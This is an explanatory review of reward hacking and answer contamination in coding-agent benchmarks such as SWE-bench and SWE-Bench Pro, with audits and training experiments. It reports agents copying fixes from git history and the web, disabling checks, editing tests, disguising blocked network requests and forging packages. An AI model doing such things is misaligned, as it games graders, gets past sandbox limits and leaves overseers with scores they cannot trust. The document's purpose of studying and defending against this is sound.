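| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch differed on any input | Tasks where it differed on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

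A patch that differs from the gold patch may still be a valid fix, so the last column better shows how often the tests accept wrong work. The rates also depend heavily on the attacker. In R2E-Gym, a set of tasks built for training, Sonnet 4 could hack between two and four of the 16 tasks Rajan could assess.

Rajan also examined patches that had passed their tests and gone into public training sets. In the data used to train the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B, 6.9% of 873 patches that differed from the reference were wrong fixes. The corresponding figures were 5.4% of 485 patches for R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 for a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. One patch checked for the random numbers used in the test and returned answers from a table. AI models made all these judgments. After a second model's review, the 6.9% figure would be 6.4% if it counted only fixes that both models judged wrong,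 and 10.5% if it counted fixes that either model judged wrong.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger audit, covering 17,861 training tasks whose tests had passed the usual check against the gold patch. An AI agent wrote plausible wrong patches and ran the tests on them. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned the full reward.

### Training the same model on weak and strong tests

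*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of how grading errors affect training. In one, training is robust to false passes and any hacking comes from the original model, while in the other, training amplifies hacking. Much of the evidence for robustness comes from experiments that flip verdicts at random. Those errors tend to average out, but a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time.

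*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested how these persistent errors affect a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing it before seeing the results. Copies of the model trained on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. One group earned rewards by passing MBPP's original tests (about three per task), and the other by passing the extra tests in MBPP+ (about 105 per task). Zhang repeated each training run five times.

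The weak tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points. The group trained on strong tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval: −0.42 to +0.74) on 292 tasks that neither group had trained on, graded with the extra tests. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points would be acceptable.

That margin is large compared with the improvement from training, which was only about 2 points on the new tasks. The results are consistent with weak tests reducing the improvement by up to about a third.

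In 47.57% of the rewarded false passes, the program was actually wrong. Most of the others came from faults in the extra tests or their inputs. The wrong programs mostly reflected mistakes the model already made before training. Samples taken before training contained the same kinds of wrong output, and the share of false passes among rewarded programs stayed roughly flat during training. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no increase in this share, though the test for one of them could have missed a moderate increase.

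Liu and colleagues found a larger effect on repository tasks. They strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks whose original tests had accepted a wrong patch, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each version. After 200 steps, the model trained on the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The model trained on the original tests had not exceeded 55.5% after 350 steps. During training, however, the model with the original tests appeared to be doing better. By step 250, it had passed 40.9% of its tasks in all eight attempts, compared with 29.0% for the model with stronger tests.

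Liu and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once, so part of the difference could be due to chance. They also used only tasks with known weaknesses, while about a third of Zhang's tasks had measurable weaknesses. The results are closer when the losses are measured as a share of the total improvement. The model in *Arctic-SWE* started at about 47%, so the weak tests produced roughly 70% of the gain from the stronger ones. Zhang's interval includes a similar proportional loss.

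### A trick that works on every task

Neither experiment gave the model one trick that would work on many tasks. In Zhang's largest persistent group of false passes, all 55 programs that were actually wrong differed from one another. A general trick is easier to learn, because success on one task makes the model more likely to use it on the next.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies logic puzzles whose grader has this kind of weakness. Each puzzle describes several trains and asks for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The weak grader checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly. A model can therefore skip the rule and list the eastbound trains by name, much as a program can store the expected output for each test. A sound grader renames the trains and cars before checking the answer, so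 a list of the old names fails but a real rule still works.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the weak grader and one with the sound grader. Both graders scored each copy's answers out of 10. For the copy trained with the weak grader, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The weak grader's score then kept rising while the sound grader's leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. For the copy trained with the sound grader, the gap stayed near zero.

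These puzzles are not programming tasks, but the comparison shows that a weak grader can teach a model to cheat. The results for released models are less clear. OLMo-3.1 32B used the shortcut on 13 of 1,000 puzzles, while OLMo-3 32B, which had less RLVR training, never used it. Since OLMo-3 32B was also trained with RLVR, this training does not always produce the shortcut.

### When training fails to produce cheating

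*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, reports that it was hard to produce cheating deliberately. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Some exploits were trivial, such as adding a particular string as a comment. Others required changing the inputs from which the grader calculated the expected outputs. A secure grader also checked each program, so the researchers could compare its results with the faulty grader's.

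One study tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless their prompts told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two graders' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks in that run were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the tests had missed.

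The researchers then trained models directly on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Qwen could find new exploits as well as GPT-OSS could, but used them less often when not asked to. EleutherAI suspects this also explains why the Qwen models learned so slowly in the earlier experiments.

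Reinforcement learning can make an exploit more likely only if the model sometimes uses it during training. Examples of cheating in earlier training could lead the model to try it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment where a model can either solve a mathematical task or alter the test harness. According to *Wrong the Same Way*, their work shows that reinforcement learning amplifies cheating that begins with a very small amount of contaminated data.

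EleutherAI has also tried to predict which exploits a model will eventually use. Its early estimates of how often each exploit would occur were too low by orders of magnitude, but the trend in those estimates correctly showed which exploits would emerge and which would not. The method still needs testing in real reinforcement learning runs.

### Does the cheating spread?

A model that learns to cheat tests might also behave badly in other situations. An Anthropic study from November 2025 reported this in models that had learned reward hacking in coding environments used for production training. Rajan cites the study as a reason to audit training tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a similar experiment that other researchers later ran with open-source coding environments.

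In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) asked whether training a model in good conduct would limit the cheating. They trained versions of GPT-OSS 20B to follow written principles, including one against ever gaming an evaluation. They then trained these versions and the original model on coding tasks that rewarded hacks.

Cheating learned on code spread mainly to other coding tasks. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on ImpossibleBench's contest problems, but only slightly on School of Reward Hacks, a set of text tasks with weak scoring rules. One of these tasks is to write a thank-you note, which is scored by counting phrases such as "grateful".

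The versions trained on principles also learned to cheat on code, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the principles. On the text tasks, they cheated less than the original model. But AI monitors caught a smaller share of their coding hacks, so a lower rate of detected cheating would not show that the principles had worked.

### Higher scores without equal gains in ability

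A model trained on one style of test can improve on benchmarks that use the same style without improving as much at programming. The rise from 3% to 38% on ImpossibleBench is direct evidence of this, because passing those problems is a sign of cheating. But the agents could see the tests, which they can't do on most public benchmarks.

Helff and colleagues find the same gap between score and ability on logic puzzles. Zhang finds it in ordinary code, but only on the training tasks. Zhang graded the new tasks only with strong tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on weak tests would have raised scores on a new benchmark with weak tests.

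Results from public leaderboards only suggest such an effect. Rajan found that 134 submissions to SWE-bench had a pass rate 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Sonnet's ability to also pass those tasks accounted for most of this gap, which suggests that they were easier to pass by any means. A modest difference remained after Rajan allowed for this, but no evidence links it to how the models were trained.

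Training on tests can also improve a model on a range of benchmarks outside its training tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks with hidden graders. The reward was the share of required checks that a solution passed, but on repository tasks it fell to zero if the solution broke any test of existing behavior. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks tested, by 4.7 to 20.0 points. Two of them used agent software that the model had not used in training. The 20-point gain represents only four more tasks out of 20, but the combined improvement was unlikely to be due to chance.

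The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks. All six benchmarks also use automatic graders, so the scores alone cannot rule out false passes. This matters most for DeepSWE, where the model gained 12.4 points and TestJack refuted many passing submissions.

Mehta and colleagues also took some of the tasks that the model solved only after training and compared its work from before and after. One task listed 20 requirements, including two methods that had to belong to a particular object. The original model wrote the two functions but put them outside the object, and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the instructions required and passed every test. This is a real improvement in following a specification, but the researchers chose the example from the trained model's successes.

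## Recorded runs: answers looked up or remembered

Every task in SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro comes from a change that a project's developers already made. Their solution is usually on GitHub, in later releases of the software and in the project's history, so an agent may be able to fetch it while working on the task. The model may also have seen the solution in training and remember it. A patch obtained either way can be correct and pass every test, so stricter tests would not reveal where it came from.

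When an agent looks up an answer, its commands appear in the trajectory, the full record of what it did, and an operator can prevent lookups by blocking access to the sources. An agent that remembers an answer from training needs no such commands, and restricting its tools does not stop it from remembering. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, points out that an agent can also look up answers newer than its training data.

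### Fixes left in the repository's history

Programmers use Git to save successive versions of a project, called commits, in a hidden folder. The SWE-bench harness sets up a task by returning the code to the commit before the fix. But the images that SWE-bench distributed (ready-made copies of each task's environment) still held later commits in that folder. An agent could run `git log --all`, find the commit that fixed the bug and copy its changes.

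Users reported the flaw in 2025. SWE-bench's maintainers then removed the future commits from their images and did more cleaning in early 2026, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 study by the software company Cursor. SWE-Bench Pro later turned out to have the same flaw.

The repair had no effect on evaluations that still used old images. IQuestLab first announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its model IQuest-Coder-V1. *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a technical review of the model, reports that outdated images had given it access to future commits. IQuestLab repeated the evaluation in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. The model lost 26 of the 500 tasks and fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 77.2%. Some of the difference could be variation between runs.

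Training tasks can have the same flaw. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the training sets SWE-Gym and OpenSWE included each project's full history, including the fix. SWE-smith, which plants artificial bugs in working code, left each bug as an unsaved change, so one Git command restored the original. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 runs that earned full rewards fetched material over the network. A model that earns rewards this way could learn to search for a published fix before trying to write one.

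### A few cases in government logs from 2025

CAISI used an AI tool to search the logs of its earlier evaluations. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents passed by reading newer versions of the code in about 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. Both cases involved o3. CAISI had given the agents internet access so they could install the software each task needed, and o3 used that access to read current code on GitHub, or to install the latest version of a library and study its source.

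Claude Opus 4 looked at future commits in some runs, but CAISI found none in which it viewed the fix for its own task. In another 0.2% of the logs, the agent passed by gaming the tests. For example, o4-mini disabled a check in the program instead of fixing the bug that made the check fail.

Unsuccessful attempts were more common. Models edited test files, but the harness restores those files before grading. o3 also tried to make the tests load a newer copy of the library, a trick that had worked for it on a GSO task. The percentages are lower bounds and describe models from 2025.

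### Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Cursor found far more copying in newer models. Jain had an AI agent read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its "max" setting. The agent saw each problem statement and trajectory, but not whether the attempt had passed.

In 57% of the 731 trajectories, Opus found the accepted pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the repository's history for the later commit containing the fix and extracted the patch. Counting only the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

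One task in a related benchmark came from a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. An agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq already on the machine, but the bug did not appear because the machine's image was built after the developers had fixed it. The agent inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it. Another agent found a web page that displayed a task's hidden tests and gold patch.

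Jain then ran the models in a stricter harness. It replaced each project's history with a single commit, restored the original history for scoring, and blocked network access except to approved package registries, the sites programmers install libraries from. The table gives scores on SWE-Bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses projects in several programming languages.

| Model and setting | Pro, standard | Pro, strict | Multilingual, standard | Multilingual, strict |
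|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | – | – | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | – | – | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro. On Multilingual, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, went from 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to 4.5 points behind.

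On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 copied the fix in 63% of its passes, or about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions. If the restrictions had no other effect, the model could still pass about three quarters of the tasks for which it had copied the fix. Copying a fix is therefore weak evidence that a model could not have written one.

The restrictions probably had other effects too. An agent without the web cannot look up documentation or an unfamiliar error message, and one without the history cannot read why a developer wrote a particular line, so the gap would overstate the effect of copying. The strict scores can also be too high, because they still include remembered fixes. Jain describes the network control as a best effort, and access to package registries could let an agent read a newer release, as o3 did in CAISI's logs. Telling the model to keep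 working without stopping also increased the number of attempts to find the answer.

Cursor sells a coding tool and uses these results to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But its own model had the largest drop in the study, which makes the results harder to dismiss as marketing. The percentages of copied fixes, unlike the scores, depend on an AI auditor whose error rate Jain does not give.

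Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models copy far more often, but adds that GPT models do not show the same increase. The UK's AI Security Institute found no clear link between capability and attempted cheating on cybersecurity tasks, where one method was searching for answers online. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of attempted cheating on these tasks, at 14.1%, compared with 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The institute attributes much of the difference between models to how developers train them.

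### Other runs with the answers blocked

The makers of SWE-Bench Pro found similar copying while revising their benchmark. Dan and colleagues report that a leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks, or about two thirds. This is close to the three quarters estimated from Cursor's figures.

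Another team's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026) blocks sites that host code, hides leftover test files and revises 102 tasks with reported faults. Dan and colleagues report that after the leaks were closed, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Random variation between runs alone should produce about as many changes in each direction. The net loss was 171 tasks. If the comparison covered all 731 public tasks, the score fell by about 23 percentage points, more than in either of Cursor's two SWE-Bench Pro comparisons in the table.

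Dan and colleagues saw much less searching on their revised set. With network access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's repository in 25. The clearer instructions may have given it less reason to search, but the model was also different from Cursor's, so the reason for the lower rate is unclear.

The final protocol lets the agent's environment reach only the server that runs the model. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to that server, and the protocol blocked it. Some agents that could not download a package forged one instead. Gemini did this in three tasks by inventing the package's security records or altering stored copies. Opus 5 and another model, Inkling, forged a package version. These patches passed in the agent's own environment but failed in a clean one, which lacked the forged files. Restricting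 network access therefore works best when patches are also graded in a separate, clean environment.

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a less restrictive version that gives the agent a fresh history and blocks five GitHub addresses. The paper warns that official copies of the benchmark may remain unpatched and that its own fixes may be incomplete. Blocking specific addresses leaves every other site open, including any that republishes the benchmark's answers.

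### Poolside tells its model not to look

Evaluators can also address leaks without closing the network. Poolside, a company that trains coding models, reported in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that all four agent benchmarks it used leaked solutions through the repository's history or web search. It removed the future commits from the affected images and offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. An AI judge and human reviewers then found no significant cheating in its runs.

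The problem returned with a later model. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) reports that the judge, which Poolside had calibrated on human-labeled trajectories, flagged fewer than 2% of attempts early in the later stages of training. As training continued, the share rose above 50% on SWE-bench-style tasks. People who read the flagged trajectories found that the model was researching the problem, finding the original pull request or repository, and applying the fix.

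Poolside kept internet access and added a short instruction not to use solutions found online. The share of flagged attempts generally fell below 2%, but the instruction did not work reliably on other benchmarks, ProgramBench and MirrorCode. Poolside also published every trajectory from its final evaluations, so outsiders can look for copying that the judge missed.

Instructing a model not to cheat preserves its access to documentation, but works only if the model obeys. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity experiments, the cheating rate was still 8.5% with the strictest wording. Laguna S 2.1 evidently responded better on most of its benchmarks, so an operator has to check each combination of model and benchmark.

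### Evidence of memory

To tell whether a model remembered an answer, researchers have to question it or find something in its work that it could hardly have known otherwise. OpenAI did both with SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them showed knowledge of this kind.

The task was to let programmers set up a group of Django forms for editing existing records without allowing new ones. The tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behavior. Django added it in 4.1. The model could have learned the name from Django's release notes or documentation without seeing the benchmark, but someone working only from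 the issue would have had to guess it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in Verified. It gave GPT-5 the task's gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out details. One AI judge rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. For the strongest cases, a second AI judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

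All three models reproduced material from original fixes, but the examples differ in strength:

- Gemini received only a task's identifier. It returned details of the issue and the corrected pattern that Django uses to check usernames. This is strong evidence, because the identifier reveals nothing about usernames.
- GPT-5.2 received the identifier and part of the issue's title. It gave the exact condition that the fix had added to Django's login code. It could have known this line from later versions of Django.
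- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that a fix to Astropy had deleted. Those lines were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and the question had already described the change. The answer shows detailed knowledge of Astropy, but not necessarily of the fix.

OpenAI concluded that each model had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training. It did not say how many tasks each model remembered, so readers cannot use the examples to correct a score. The same method found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word.

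A more direct check is to search the training data, if available. Prathifkumar and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier search of the training data for StarCoder, a coding model, that found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified and 8.7% of the full SWE-bench. The presence of a task does not prove that the model can recall it, and most leading developers do not publish their training data.

In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker named Heiner described an investigation at Surge AI that compared how well Claude Opus had memorized the contents of SWE-bench Verified with how well it had memorized the rest of the same repositories. Any good coding model will know a popular project like Django well, so unusual familiarity with the benchmark's own tasks is better evidence of contamination than familiarity with the project in general. Heiner said the investigators found very clear evidence that Opus had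 memorized much of the benchmark.

In Cursor's runs, the agents mostly used the web, but Endor Labs, a security company that runs a benchmark of coding agents, found in its updated audit that recall from training was the most common confirmed form of cheating. Blocking access to the web and the repository history may therefore leave most of a benchmark's contamination in place.

### How an unstated requirement rewards a model that has seen the fix

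Faulty tests and contamination do more harm together than separately. When a test requires a name that isn't in the task description, a model has to guess the name unless it has memorized the fix.

Suppose that 40 of a benchmark's 500 tasks have tests like this, and that two models can write a working solution to all 40. Model A has never seen the fixes and guesses the required name correctly one time in ten, so it passes 4. Model B remembers the fixes for 20 of the tasks and passes those, then guesses correctly on 2 of the others. B leads by 18 tasks, or 3.6 percentage points, because A has a higher false-fail rate, even though both models are equally good at the work.

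The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen by 6 points in the six months before OpenAI's audit, so a few dozen tasks of this kind can affect a score as much as half a year of reported progress. This does not prove that memory caused the rise, because earlier models may have passed some of the same tasks.

An agent that fetches the fix gains the same advantage. One agent in Cursor's study obtained a task's hidden test files and copied the exact error message they required. A model that failed all 200 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI's AI reviewers judged broken could have scored at most 72.6%. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in the standard harness and 73.0% in the strict one. This drop would be expected if many of the lost passes were on broken tasks, where the fix supplied details missing from the instructions. The closeness of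 73.0% to 72.6% could also be a coincidence, and only a list of the tasks whose results changed would settle it.

The results on the revised benchmark fit this explanation. After engineers added the missing requirements or removed the faulty tasks, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks without network access. But Opus 5 is a newer model and may have memorized fixes that it could not look up.

Even when the task states the required name, a model that has memorized the fix has an advantage, because the fix also shows which files to change and which edge cases the developers considered. Contamination can therefore raise scores even on a benchmark with fair tests.

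### When looking up a fix is ordinary engineering

A programmer who finds a bug in a popular library should check whether someone has already fixed it. The published fix has usually been reviewed, and applying it takes less time than writing a new one. If a company runs an old version of Django and needs a fix that exists in a newer version, most of the work is finding that fix. Poolside calls looking up existing fixes good behavior for a coding agent, but acknowledges that it makes the benchmark's results harder to interpret.

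The same search changes what a score means when people use it to predict how an agent will handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet. A developer with a new bug can read earlier commits to learn why a line exists, but can't read the commit that will fix the bug. A harness that removes only the future commits reproduces this situation more closely than one that removes the whole history, as Cursor's did.

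Whether copying counts as cheating therefore depends on what the evaluation is for. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. NIST also applies the term when a model breaks no explicit rule. By this definition, an agent can cheat on SWE-bench by running a search that its user would welcome at work. Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow broad access, because they test how well an agent uses everything around a real codebase.

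Appen, which helped Poolside detect reward hacking, argues in *When an Agent Passes the Test but Misses the Point* that evaluators who want realistic internet access cannot remove every published answer. Private code reduces the problem but does not always solve it. The software company Superconductor built a benchmark from its own pull requests, and Rajendhran reports that agents still looked up the originals.

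Ganhotra argues that leaderboards should publish checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Operators of public benchmarks could also report scores with and without access to the answers. Opus 4.8's 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro estimates how often it produces a passing patch when it may be able to look up the fix. Its 73.0% is a better guide to how it would do on a new bug, although that score may still include fixes the model remembered.
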